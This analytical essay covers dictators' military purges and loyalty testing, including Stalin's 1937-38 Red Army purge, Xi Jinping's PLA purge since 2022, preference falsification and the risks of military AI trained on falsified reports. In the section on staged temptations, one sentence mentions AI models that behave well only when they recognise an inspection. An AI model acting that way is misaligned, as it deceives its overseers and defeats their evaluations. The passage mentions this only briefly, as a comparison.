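Some purges target particular officers because the ruler believes they are preparing a coup. These purges require good information but only a few arrests. Other purges are meant to break networks. A general who has promoted the same men for twenty years could call on them in a crisis, whether or not he has ever thought of doing so. The ruler therefore removes the general's protégés too, or scatters them among distant posts. He may also want to frighten the remaining officers, which depends more on the purge being visible than on the victims being guilty.

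These aims can conflict, because fear protects a ruler only while officers believe that loyalty will keep them safe. If, for example, a loyal officer runs a 5 per cent risk of arrest and a plotter runs a 60 per cent risk, most officers will stay loyal. If the purge widens until loyal officers run a 50 per cent risk, plotting is hardly more dangerous than staying loyal, and a successful coup would end the danger. A ruler who purges widely to break networks therefore needs something else to keep officers from plotting, such as close surveillance or uncertainty about whom they can trust.

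### When do dictators purge?

Jun Koga Sudduth argued in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017) that a dictator does better to purge when his rivals are temporarily too weak to resist than when a coup seems most likely. Officers threatened with a purge may strike first, as Idi Amin did.

Suppose a ruler thinks certain generals have a 30 per cent chance of overthrowing him in the coming years if he leaves them alone. If he moves against them, they will fight back at once. While their divisions are camped outside the capital, they would have a 50 per cent chance of winning that fight, so he leaves them in place. If the divisions go to the border and that chance falls to 10 per cent, he should purge the generals immediately, although they are no more hostile than before.

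Sudduth expected such an opening soon after a successful coup, when the new ruler has just shown that enough of the army will follow him. In her data, dictators who had taken power in coups purged more often in that early period. This is a little hard to reconcile with Albrecht's finding that coups in the Middle East and North Africa also clustered just after a change of power. Some of those coups may have been resistance to purges, or the safe period may be very short.

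If Sudduth is right, a purge is often a sign that the ruler feels secure, and the benefits of purging are hard to measure. Rulers who purge at safe moments would probably have survived for a while anyway. If a ruler's victims overthrow him before he can finish, historians are likely to record a coup and overlook the purge.

### The Red Army in 1937 and 1938

Stalin had defeated his main political rivals years before he turned on the Red Army. In May 1937 he weakened his most prominent victim, Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, by moving him from Moscow to a provincial command on the Volga, where police arrested him within two weeks. In June a secret court condemned Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders, and executioners shot them within hours. Interrogators had forced them to confess. Soviet judges cleared all eight in 1957, and historians have found no convincing evidence of a plot.

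The arrests then spread to officers who had served with the condemned men or owed them promotions. Yefim Shchadenko, who ran the army's personnel directorate, reported the totals in the spring of 1940. His figures leave out the air force.

| | 1937 | 1938 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers dismissed | 18,658 | 16,362 | 35,020 |
| Of these, arrested | 4,474 | 5,032 | 9,506 |
| Of these, later reinstated | 4,661 | 6,333 | 10,994 |

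Shchadenko's total includes men who lost their posts because of drunkenness or illness, so political dismissals were somewhat fewer. The army permanently lost fewer than a tenth of its officers in each year. Western writers once thought that Stalin had removed between a quarter and a half of the officer corps, because they underestimated its size and the number of officers who came back. Konstantin Rokossovsky, for example, was arrested in 1937 and released in 1940, and he commanded the victory parade in Moscow in 1945. The losses were far heavier at the top, where Stalin purged three of the five marshals and most of the army and corps commanders.

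The purge may help explain the disasters of 1941, when Germany destroyed whole Soviet armies within weeks. Marshal Aleksandr Vasilevsky later said that without the purge of 1937 there might have been no war in 1941. The army had lost most of its experienced senior commanders, and their successors had risen too fast to learn their jobs. Fear may have done as much harm as inexperience. In March 1941 the head of military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, gave Stalin fairly accurate information about German plans but concluded that most warnings of an attack that spring were disinformation. Stalin wanted to hear this, and his police had shot several of Golikov's predecessors.

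Roger Reese's *The Red Army and the Great Purges* (1993) gives more weight to the army's growth than to the purge. The army grew from about 1.5 million men in 1938 to about 5 million in June 1941, and no army could have trained enough officers for that in three years. Reinstating everyone Stalin had dismissed would have met only a small part of the need. Two campaigns also count against the purge as a full explanation. The purged Red Army defeated the Japanese in Mongolia in August 1939, and in 1940 Germany crushed the French army, which had not been purged.

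Reese's argument is convincing about the shortage of junior officers, but it matters less for the top of the army, where a few hundred people made the decisions and the purge was most severe. Stalin's refusal to let his forces prepare probably did more damage than either the shortage or the purge at the top, though generals who remembered 1937 were unlikely to argue with him.

### China's purge since 2022

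Xi Jinping removed several of China's most senior generals in his first five years in power. A much larger purge became visible in 2023, when the defence minister, Li Shangfu, lost his post. The fullest count is in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It lists 101 senior officers whom Xi had purged or may have purged since 2022. The authorities had officially removed 36 of them. The other 65 had disappeared from view, usually missing meetings they should have attended.

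Absence is an imperfect sign of a purge. Wang Qiang, who led the Central Theater Command, vanished and then reappeared, though he later lost the post. Dong Jun, the current defence minister, seems to have survived an investigation. On the other hand, the CSIS (2026) database excludes officers below lieutenant general or the naval equivalent, and it stops at 20 February 2026.

Even so, 41 of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or became full generals afterwards had been purged or were missing. They included 29 of the 35 officers Xi himself had promoted to that rank since 2020. Eleven of the purged officers had already retired. All four past commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, were among the purged or missing. Only 11 of 52 key posts had permanent holders, while acting officers filled another 23.

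On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Zhang, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), had fought in the war with Vietnam in 1979, and his father had been a close friend of Xi's father. Liu headed the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Their removal left the seven-seat commission with two members, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin.

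The party took eight months to finish the case. On 21 September its Politburo approved the commission's reports on both men and expelled them from the party and the military, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). By 23 September the authorities had not announced any criminal punishment. They had already given two former defence ministers, Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe, suspended death sentences for corruption.

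The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October and confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior figures. Hu (2026), in *The Fifth Plenum*, counts 17 civilians and 16 military officers, with Zhang Youxia at the head of the military list. The CPC Central Committee's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) gives the attendance as 162 full members and 117 alternates, out of the 205 and 171 elected by the party congress in 2022. One analyst calculated that this turnout of 74 per cent was the lowest since Mao's time.

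The same meeting raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, which had had no military member since Zhang Youxia's fall. *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) notes that he is also the only general left on the CMC. A former political commissar, he made his career investigating other officers. *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026) cites a New York Times report that he has led the purge.

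His rise points to a danger in purging an army. Whoever runs the investigations learns everyone's secrets and can ruin rivals, so he may become a threat himself. Stalin solved this by replacing the head of his secret police, Nikolai Yezhov, in 1938 and having him shot in 1940. Xi has so far divided the work. In July 2026 he put another officer, Zhang Shuguang, in charge of the military's anti-corruption body, according to AsiaOne's *China’s Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026). The appointment may have been an ordinary succession, since Zhang Shengmin had already become a vice-chairman.

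Mann (2026) reports in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* that five of the commission's seven seats were still empty in early November. The party could have filled them at the October meeting. James Char, a scholar of the Chinese military in Singapore, had predicted in September that they would stay empty until the party congress in late 2027.

### Corruption, networks or performance?

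The party gives corruption and disloyalty as its reasons. Official accounts of the two generals' cases mention "exceptionally large sums of money", according to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). The authorities also accused them of forming cliques and factions, a charge that *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) calls unprecedented. In January the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, had accused them of trampling on the chairman responsibility system, which gives Xi the final say over the military.

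Chinese defenders of the purge say it makes the army stronger. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) quotes Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, who argues that removing corrupt officers improves cohesion and fighting power. He rejects the idea that Xi is concentrating power in his own hands, saying the army has always been under the party's absolute leadership. The claim about corruption has some merit, because dishonest procurement in the Rocket Force could leave China with missiles that do not work.

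But corruption doesn't explain which generals are purged. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, the political scientist Thomas Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia a red herring, because everyone near the top of the army has paid bribes, taken them or tolerated them. If nearly every general is guilty, the leader can use the charge against any of them. Christensen thinks Xi either saw Zhang as a political threat or took his slow progress towards Xi's military goals as disloyalty. He adds that the two explanations may be hard to separate.

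John Culver, a former CIA analyst of China, thinks Xi wants to break the patronage networks of serving and retired generals. He compares this purge with the one that followed the 1989 crackdown, when many commanders resisted using troops against the protesters. Over the next three years, rival camps replaced six of the seven regional commanders, and the CMC shrank from ten members to four. In Culver's view, Xi is making sure the army would obey in another such crisis.

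Taylor Fravel, who studies Chinese strategy, puts more weight on performance. He calculates that the purge has affected about 52 per cent of the 176 most senior army positions, and infers from its depth that Xi is dissatisfied with how the leadership has done its job.

Culver's explanation seems to fit the pattern best. A retired general has no troops to use in a coup and no job in which he could perform poorly, but he still has protégés. Xi has also removed followers of Zhang Youxia and of Miao Hua, who had run the army's political work and therefore influenced promotions. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether any of these officers was plotting. Sudduth's argument suggests that Xi would have been less willing to purge so many generals if he had thought they could retaliate soon. He began this round after securing a third term as party leader, which is consistent with her view but does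 not prove it.

The purge has not stopped the army from operating, and Chinese military activity around Taiwan, Japan and the South China Sea increased overall in 2025. China had more trouble with larger exercises. Its exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. In 2024 it began each of two big exercises around Taiwan within four days of the event that provoked it, but the first such exercise of 2025 took 19 days to begin, and Lin and colleagues judge that the army organised it hastily. The delay may have had political causes, but it came just after the officers who would have planned the exercise had disappeared.

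Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University expects the disruption to pass, and younger generals to be better educated, more familiar with new technology and more trusted by Xi. He fears, however, that they will lack the standing to argue with Xi if he becomes too optimistic about a war. Christensen warns that if Zhang Youxia fell partly because he doubted that the army could meet Xi's goals, his successors have good reason to pass on only good news.

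### False reports and military AI

Military AI might seem to be a way to make up for the loss of commanders. In *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul used thousands of Chinese procurement requests to show how widely China's army is developing AI for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. They suggested China's leaders might use decision-support systems to compensate for officers they consider inexperienced and do not fully trust.

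Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this will work. Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, examined how PLA Daily writes about AI. He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 on AI, command or party control. He searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords, such as phrases saying that the commander decides or that humans bear final responsibility.

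In the army's official newspaper, articles that gave the human commander the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of this increase reflects growing interest in the subject, since articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, and those linking AI to command roughly tripled. Still, the newspaper's writers have kept telling officers that commanders are irreplaceable while Xi has been removing them. They defend commanders mainly on operational grounds, arguing that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Such arguments outnumber appeals to party control by more than 20 to one.

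Lim worries mainly about the information such systems would use. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear learns that reporting bad news is dangerous, so he says his unit is ready when it isn't. Suppose 25 of a brigade's 40 missile launchers work, but its commander reports that 38 do. A planning system that relies on his report will assign the brigade targets it cannot hit. If developers train a model on years of such reports, it may also learn that units are usually ready and exercises usually succeed. Other analysts had already warned that the purge would mislead Xi in this way. Lim adds that the machines intended to correct for weak commanders would repeat those commanders' false reports and make them seem more objective.

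The leadership knows that officers falsify reports. Disciplinary rules the CMC issued at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results. Lim found about 340 PLA Daily articles linking AI to matters such as data quality or biased samples. The yearly number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But he found no article connecting officers' political reasons for lying with the quality of the data that military AI would use.

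The lack of discussion in the newspaper is weak evidence that officers don't understand the problem, as Lim recognises. They may understand it but be unable to write about it there, because they would have to blame Xi's purge. Lim replies that an army cannot easily fix a problem it is not allowed to discuss in print. That is fair, but the army may discuss it in classified reports, which he could not search. Keyword counts can also miss articles that make the connection in unusual words.

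The argument applies less to military AI that mainly uses sensor data, such as systems that recognise targets in images or track submarines, because these are much less exposed to false readiness reports. The risk is greatest for decision-support tools that draw on readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. Even there, developers could catch some of the lies by comparing units' reports with fuel use, maintenance records or satellite images. This would work only until officers learned to falsify those records too, and only if somebody were willing to tell Xi the results.

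## How can a ruler tell loyal officers from pretenders?

An officer who is afraid to report a broken missile launcher will be even more afraid to admit that he dislikes the ruler. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the resulting problem the dictator's dilemma. In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), he observes that dictators cannot use force or money to find out whether people genuinely worship them or do so only on command. The Roman emperor Nero, for example, was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize, and some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner. Nero believed the praise and concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

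Wintrobe inferred that the more power a dictator has, the more people hide their views from him and the more he has to fear. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, think this is only partly right, because the police who frighten people into silence can also break up an uprising. In their model, a ruler and an opposition both see a public show of support, and neither knows how much of it is sincere. The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which is expensive but always works. The opposition then decides whether to challenge him.

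Suppose a ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, and the opposition will challenge him only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 30 per cent. In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler might draw cheering crowds one time in five. Cheers then raise the chance that he is popular to 77 per cent, and the opposition does not challenge him. In a harsher regime, where fear makes crowds cheer an unpopular ruler half the time, cheers raise that chance only to 57 per cent. The opposition will then challenge him unless he mobilises, but he may gamble on being popular to save the expense. In a very harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler gets cheers nine times in ten, he learns almost nothing from them. But his forces are already on the payroll, so he can mobilise them cheaply and be safe.

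In this account, Romania's Nicolae Ceauşescu gambled and lost. On 21 December 1989 he addressed a crowd in Bucharest that party officials had hastily assembled, and video shows his shock when people began to jeer. His fall also shows why Wintrobe's pessimism may fit armies better than the general public. In the model, forces always obey when the ruler mobilises them, but a ruler who doubts his officers cannot count on that. Romania's army changed sides the day after the speech, and soldiers shot Ceauşescu on 25 December.

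### Why a unanimous army can change sides

Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view or loyalty one does not hold, because one fears the consequences of honesty. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah of Iran fled, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive.

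*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argues that people choose which side to support in public by weighing reputation and integrity. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments that come with being seen on a side, and a side can offer more as it grows. Integrity matters because people dislike professing what they don't believe. People change sides once the opposition looks large enough, and the size at which a person switches is called their threshold.

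A simple version of the model shows where thresholds come from. Let *x* be how strongly an officer privately prefers the opposition, from 0 to 1, let *S* be the share of officers openly supporting it, and let *n* be the weight he gives to integrity compared with reputation. Supporting the ruler is worth (1 − *S*) + *n*(1 − *x*) to him, and supporting the opposition is worth *S* + *nx*. He changes sides when

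*S* > ½ + *n*(½ − *x*)

If *n* is 0.8, an officer who wholly rejects the ruler (*x* = 1) changes sides once more than 10 per cent of his colleagues have. An officer who only slightly prefers the opposition (*x* = 0.6) waits until more than 42 per cent have.

Suppose a ruler has ten colonels in the capital. One is willing to defy him alone. Two would join if two others already had, and the remaining seven are waiting for three, four, five and so on up to nine others. The first colonel speaks out, nobody follows, and the other nine still look loyal. Then the police arrest the brother of a colonel who was waiting for two others, and in his anger he needs only one. He joins the first colonel. This brings in the other colonel who was waiting for two, then the one waiting for three, and so on until all ten have turned against the ruler. The colonels' opinions of the ruler have barely changed, so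 knowing those opinions would not have warned him unless he also knew how many others each colonel was waiting for.

Kuran was writing about mass revolutions and left out palace coups. He assumed that people ignore their own effect on the outcome, which makes sense for a shopkeeper but not for a general with a division near the palace. The model is therefore a better description of officers who wait and see than of ringleaders.

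Explaining a sudden collapse by preferences that nobody could see beforehand is suspiciously easy, so it helps that researchers have also measured falsification while a regime was still standing. Vladimir Putin's popularity soared after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and *Authoritarian rallying as reputational cascade* found that three-quarters of those who rallied to him were dissembling to some degree. The study combined a survey of the same people before and after the annexation with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Only some of them get a list that includes the sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it.

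A ruler could in principle use this method to learn how many of his officers are disloyal, but not which ones. Officers who doubted that the survey was anonymous would still lie.

### Testing 1,000 officers

Suppose a ruler knows that 50 of his 1,000 officers are disloyal, but not which ones. He gives them all a loyalty test, such as an interview with a party committee. Loyal officers pass 98 per cent of the time. Disloyal officers know what the committee wants to hear, and 90 per cent of them pass. Of the 24 officers who fail, 19 are loyal. The other 45 disloyal officers are among the 976 who pass, so the disloyal share falls only from 5 per cent to about 4.6 per cent.

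Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. Five rounds would remove about 20 disloyal officers and 91 loyal ones, and 3.3 per cent of those left would still be disloyal. Even that result depends on each round being independent of the last, and someone who can fool a committee once can probably do it again.

The ruler does much better if the test is harder for pretenders than for loyal officers. If only 30 per cent of disloyal officers can bring themselves to do what it requires, and loyal officers pass as often as before, 54 officers fail and 35 of them are disloyal. Fifteen disloyal officers remain among the 946 who pass, or 1.6 per cent, though fifteen well-placed officers may be enough for a coup. An act of this kind is a costly signal, which shows loyalty because a disloyal person would find it harder or more expensive to perform. Making a test equally unpleasant for everyone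 is not enough, because that puts off loyal officers as well.

### Flattery as a signal

Victor Shih argued in a 2008 article on "nauseating" displays of loyalty that praising a leader could be evidence of loyalty in China because it was risky for the official who did it. After Mao's death, the party discouraged personality cults, so officials who grovelled to a leader earned their colleagues' contempt, and a rival faction was unlikely to accept them if their patron fell. Shih searched provincial newspapers from 2000 to 2004 for articles on the "Three Represents", the doctrine of Jiang Zemin, who led the party until 2002. Newspapers in provinces run by Jiang's protégés were more likely to echo it.

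Zeng's *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China* applied similar methods to the years 2005 to 2012 and found the opposite. In provinces where the governor or party secretary was a protégé of the new leader, Hu Jintao, the main newspaper printed about 23 per cent fewer articles on Hu's doctrine. Provinces run by Jiang's associates printed about 44 per cent fewer on Jiang's, although he had retired by then. These percentages are a rough guide, because the statistical model scored each province against the year's average instead of using raw counts.

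Zeng suggests that known protégés had better ways to show loyalty, such as voting with their patron in the Central Committee or protecting his family's businesses. Officials without such ties used praise to attract a patron. Timing probably mattered too. Jiang launched his campaign near the end of his term, when few outsiders would have wanted to tie themselves to him, while Hu launched his near the beginning. A leader who assumed that the provinces offering the most praise were the most loyal would have been roughly right in 2002 and wrong in 2008. Both studies are about civilian officials, and generals may behave differently.

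Flattery can also be psychologically difficult. Kuran told Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences, but some mind it more than others. Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, identify two kinds of people who find it easy. Loyal people half believe the absurd praise, and unscrupulous people don't mind lying. A dictator can use both, because he also needs people for jobs such as running prisons. In their model, watching who joins in the cult improves a dictator's appointments in a wide range of circumstances, especially when the trait that makes flattery easy is also the one he wants.

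This is more reassuring for a ruler who needs a torturer than for one choosing the commander of his guard. If the praise in the earlier example is degrading enough to put off a fifth of the loyal officers, but 90 per cent of pretenders still pass, then 190 loyal officers fail and only five disloyal ones do. The share of disloyal officers rises from 5 per cent before the test to 5.6 per cent among those who pass, so the ruler would have done better without it.

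The political scientist Xavier Marquez raises a related objection in *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020). If the rewards are large enough, opportunists will copy whatever loyal people say, and the ruler has to demand something more extreme. Crabtree and his co-authors accept that old acts lose their value this way. Marquez elsewhere cites the historian Malte Rolf, who writes that so many Soviet institutions took leaders' names in the 1930s that the honour no longer distinguished anybody.

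Marquez also doubts that leaders learned much from the best-known cults. Lazar Kaganovich, one of the main promoters of Stalin's cult, seems to have revered him. But Stalin could judge his colleagues' ruthlessness from what they had already done, and he put the secret police under Lavrenty Beria, who would probably have betrayed anyone if he gained enough by it. In China, Mao's defence minister, Lin Biao, promoted the Mao cult but had no illusions about Mao. Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country in 1971, and the party accused him of plotting to kill Mao. In Marquez's view, these cults mainly made it harder for opponents to act together. That fits Kuran's theory, because constant praise hides dissenters from one another as well as from the ruler, so it can protect him even if he learns nothing from it about who is loyal.

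### Informers

An informer can hear what officers say when they think the ruler isn't listening. Informers work best against active plots, because plotters have to recruit. If one officer in ten is an informer and a plotter has to approach ten colleagues, he has about a 35 per cent chance of avoiding every informer. Many would-be plotters will realise this and never start.

Informers are much less useful against an officer who confides in nobody and plans to join a coup only once it is succeeding. They may also make such officers more common, because people who fear informers learn to keep quiet.

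Informers also have their own interests. If the police pay for reports of plots, some informers will invent them, and others will take money from both sides. Yevno Azef, a paid agent of the tsar's secret police, also led the terrorist wing of Russia's Socialist Revolutionary Party. In 1904 he organised the assassination of the interior minister, whose ministry was paying him. Overlapping security agencies like Iraq's can expose a lone liar, but these agencies help less when all of them gain from finding traitors, because they may all accuse the same innocent man.

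### Shared crimes

A ruler can make betrayal more dangerous for everyone instead of trying to find out who is loyal. In July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein announced the discovery of a plot at a meeting of senior members of the ruling Baath Party, and guards led the accused out of the hall. He later had other party leaders join the firing squads that shot those condemned to death. Whatever the leaders who took part thought of Saddam, they could now expect little mercy from a later government that investigated the killings.

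Shared guilt binds officers to a ruler much as fear kept many Alawites fighting for the Asads, and a believable offer of amnesty can weaken either bond. Shared guilt also does little to stop accomplices from turning on the ruler together. The commanders who overthrew Omar al-Bashir in Sudan had fought for him in Darfur, and the International Criminal Court had charged him over atrocities there. By keeping power themselves, they probably faced less risk of prosecution than they would have under a civilian government. The officers most compromised by a ruler's crimes may therefore have the strongest reason to make sure that one of them succeeds him.

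### Staged temptations

A ruler's agents can also pose as plotters and see who joins them or fails to report them. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police ran a fake monarchist underground called the Trust. It attracted real opponents of the regime, including the British agent Sidney Reilly, whom the police captured in 1925.

Once officers know about such traps, real plotters find it much harder to recruit. An officer who would like to join a plot has to consider that the man inviting him may be working for the ruler, so his safest course is to report the invitation. Reporting a plot then no longer proves loyalty, because disloyal officers have reason to do it too.

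The traps are also likely to miss the most dangerous officers. In an earlier example, an officer joined a coup only if he thought its chance of success was above three in four. A vague proposal from a few acquaintances will not look that promising, so he will report it and improve his reputation. The trap will instead catch reckless officers and some who would never have plotted without encouragement. AI models that behave well when they recognise an inspection pose a similar problem. To tempt a careful officer, the ruler would have to stage a plot that looked likely to succeed. That would spread the belief that the ruler was about to fall, which can bring him down if Kuran is right.

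### The Hefei loyalty machine

All of these methods infer loyalty from what people do or say. In 2022, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a research institute in China's Anhui province, claimed to have a more direct method. It posted a video on the social network Weibo to mark the Communist Party's anniversary on 1 July. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party* reports that the video showed a researcher sitting at a screen, taking a test and receiving a score. The equipment combined facial expressions, skin conductivity and EEG readings, which record the brain's electrical activity. The institute claimed it could measure how far party members "feel grateful" to the party, obey it and follow its lead. It had monitored 43 party members on its own research team, according to a report in The Times that Asia Financial relayed.

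Weibo users compared the device to "high-tech brainwashing" and to George Orwell's *1984*. The post soon disappeared, but a text summary survived on the Internet Archive. Song Da'an, a sociologist in Anhui, told Radio Free Asia that the subject was too politically sensitive.

A machine that really worked would be valuable to a ruler, even if it made many mistakes. Suppose it flagged 90 per cent of disloyal officers and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of loyal ones. Among the earlier 1,000 officers, it would flag 45 disloyal and 95 loyal ones. About two-thirds of those flagged would be loyal, but only five disloyal officers would remain among the other 860. A ruler with plenty of officers to spare might accept that.

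The Hefei device was probably much less accurate than that. Much of the institute's description concerned how well people concentrated on and absorbed political lessons, and an opponent of the party can study its doctrine closely. To show that the machine detected disloyalty, the researchers would have needed to test a group of people they already knew to be disloyal, and 43 colleagues who had agreed to a test at work were unlikely to include such a group.

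Bodily signals are also ambiguous. Song said the technology was based on the polygraph, which records signs of stress such as sweating and a faster pulse. A loyal officer may show these signs because he fears failing the test, while a practised liar may stay calm. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

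## Does indoctrination produce lasting loyalty?

A ruler who cannot find out what his officers believe can try to shape their beliefs instead. Indoctrination means teaching people a single doctrine for years and shutting out rival views, so that they come to believe it. Rulers have done this through schools, youth movements, radio and daily political lessons in the barracks.

It is hard to know whether indoctrination has worked, because a soldier who holds his position under fire may have motives other than belief in the cause. He may not want to let down the men beside him, or he may fear his own side's firing squads or what the enemy does to prisoners.

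These motives produce similar behavior in battle, but they weaken for different reasons. A soldier who believes in the cause can keep fighting among strangers, though he may stop if events discredit it. Attachment to comrades weakens when casualties break up the unit, and because it isn't tied to a particular cause, friends can also desert together. Fear keeps soldiers fighting only while the threat remains.

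### Why did German soldiers keep fighting?

The German army fought until May 1945, long after it could hope to win. In a 1948 article, the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz argued that Nazi convictions had little to do with this. They thought a soldier fought for his "primary group", the small circle of comrades he lived with, which gave him affection, respect and security. He kept going as long as the group held together and its officers looked after him. If casualties or failing supplies broke it up, he thought mainly of his own survival. Shils and Janowitz did allow belief some role. Fritz (1996) points out in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World* that they recognised a hard core of fervent Nazis and a widespread trust in Hitler's good intentions that lasted until late in the war.

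The army's organisation fitted their theory. Men from the same region trained and went to the front together, and the wounded usually returned to their old units.

Their evidence was weaker because it came from interviews and questionnaires with prisoners whom the Western Allies captured near the end of the war or just after it. Bartov (1991), in *Hitler's Army*, objects that most German soldiers fought in the east, while these men had most recently fought in the west. The prisoners also had good reason to hide Nazi beliefs from their captors. Some may have surrendered because they had already lost heart, and all of them spoke as the regime was collapsing or after it had fallen.

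Bartov's main argument is that the German army held together on the Eastern Front even after its primary groups had disintegrated. The Grossdeutschland Regiment, an elite unit of about 6,000 men, had lost 4,070 men and 125 officers by the end of 1941. In February 1942 its last battalion came back from an operation with three officers and about thirty men. The 18th Panzer Division lost more than half its original men and four-fifths of its officers in nine months. The 12th Infantry Division was so short of men that one of its companies contained soldiers from seventeen units. If comradeship had been holding the army together, the army should have collapsed that winter, but it fought for three more years.

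Bartov thinks belief kept German soldiers fighting in the east after losses had weakened their primary groups. School, the Hitler Youth and the army's own propaganda had taught soldiers that their Soviet enemies were subhuman and that defeat would end civilisation. He thinks fear also mattered, since the army executed some 15,000 of its own men. He supports the argument about belief by comparing the two fronts. Units in the west had suffered less, so their primary groups should have been stronger, yet their soldiers surrendered more readily.

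This comparison supports Bartov's argument less than it seems to. A soldier who cared nothing for Nazism still had reason to fight harder in the east, because he was much more likely to die in Soviet captivity. Bartov himself says soldiers judged this risk correctly. Many Alawites in Syria fought on for a similar reason. Propaganda increased German soldiers' fear of the Red Army, but so did their knowledge of what their own army had done in the Soviet Union.

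Soldiers' letters are the other main evidence for belief. Between forty and fifty billion letters passed to and from the front, far too many for the censors to open them all. Fritz argues that nobody forced soldiers to praise the regime, and that many did so sincerely. He thinks that Bartov concentrates too much on hatred, and that soldiers also liked the Nazi promise of a national community without class divisions, which they felt had made up for the failures of the First World War. But a soldier who criticised the government in a letter risked execution, so praise is bound to be easier to find than doubt. Both historians also quote university students who died in the war, and students probably wrote more about its meaning than the average infantryman.

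Comradeship may also have lasted better than Bartov allows. According to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare, most divisions kept drawing recruits from the same region, so their men still had much in common. Strangers can become close within days if their lives depend on each other. Fritz describes Elliot Chodoff's compromise, that ideology prepared men for battle and loyalty to comrades took over once the fighting began. That is plausible but hard to test with interviews and letters, because prisoners had reason to hide their Nazism and letter writers had reason to exaggerate it.

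### Radio, arrests and medals

In *Propaganda and combat motivation*, Barber and Miller (2019) combined records of German soldiers' performance with data on how far each man could have been exposed to Nazi radio. Soldiers with greater potential exposure were more likely to win decorations for valour, even after Barber and Miller adjusted for the men's social and economic background, features of their home districts such as urbanisation, and signs of how much combat they had seen.

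This is good evidence that propaganda changed how some men fought, but it is less certain that it made them braver. Not everyone who could receive the broadcasts listened to them, and officers may have been quicker to recommend enthusiastic Nazis for medals.

Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, used medals and casualties to study fear in the Red Army. From 106 million declassified personnel records, they reconstructed the service of about 11.6 million soldiers. They counted how many people the secret police had arrested before the war within 10 kilometres of each soldier's birthplace. The police worked to quotas and often chose their victims arbitrarily, so neighbouring villages could have very different numbers of arrests. The study compared soldiers born in the same 25-by-25-kilometre square and, separately, soldiers born on either side of a border between a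 region where the police had made unusually many arrests and one where they had made fewer.

The table shows the estimated effect of 32 arrests near a soldier's birthplace, compared with none.

| Outcome | Share of all soldiers | Effect, comparing within squares | Effect, comparing across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 points | +6.3 points |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
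| Won a medal for valour | 17.9% | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

Soldiers from places with more arrests were more likely to fight until they fell and somewhat less likely to flee, but they won fewer medals. Rozenas and his co-authors explain this with a model in which repression makes a soldier less willing to fight for the state and more afraid of disobeying it. Let *w* be the effort he would freely have made without repression, *o* the effort his orders demand, and *r* the repression he has seen. Let *α* be how strongly repression alienates him and *δ* how strongly it frightens him. He chooses his effort *a* to make this sum as small as possible:

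(*a* − (*w* − *αr*))² + *δr*(*o* − *a*)²

The second term is his expected punishment, which applies only if he does less than his orders demand. If *o* is 10 and *α*, *δ* and *r* are all 1, fear of punishment raises a reluctant soldier's effort from 4 to 6.5. An eager soldier's effort falls from 14 to 13. He was already doing more than his orders required, so fear gives him no reason to do more, and he is less motivated than before.

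The result on flight is the least certain and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The study also counts missing men among those who fled or surrendered. Soviet officers often reported prisoners as missing, but some of the missing had died fighting. Soldiers in an encircled army also often had no real choice about surrender.

Rozenas and colleagues cannot rule out that discrimination explains the pattern, with commanders treating men from heavily repressed places as expendable and denying them medals. But they note that recruiting offices did not know how many of a man's neighbours the police had arrested, so such discrimination would have been difficult to organise. The pattern also appeared among men serving in the same units at the same time.
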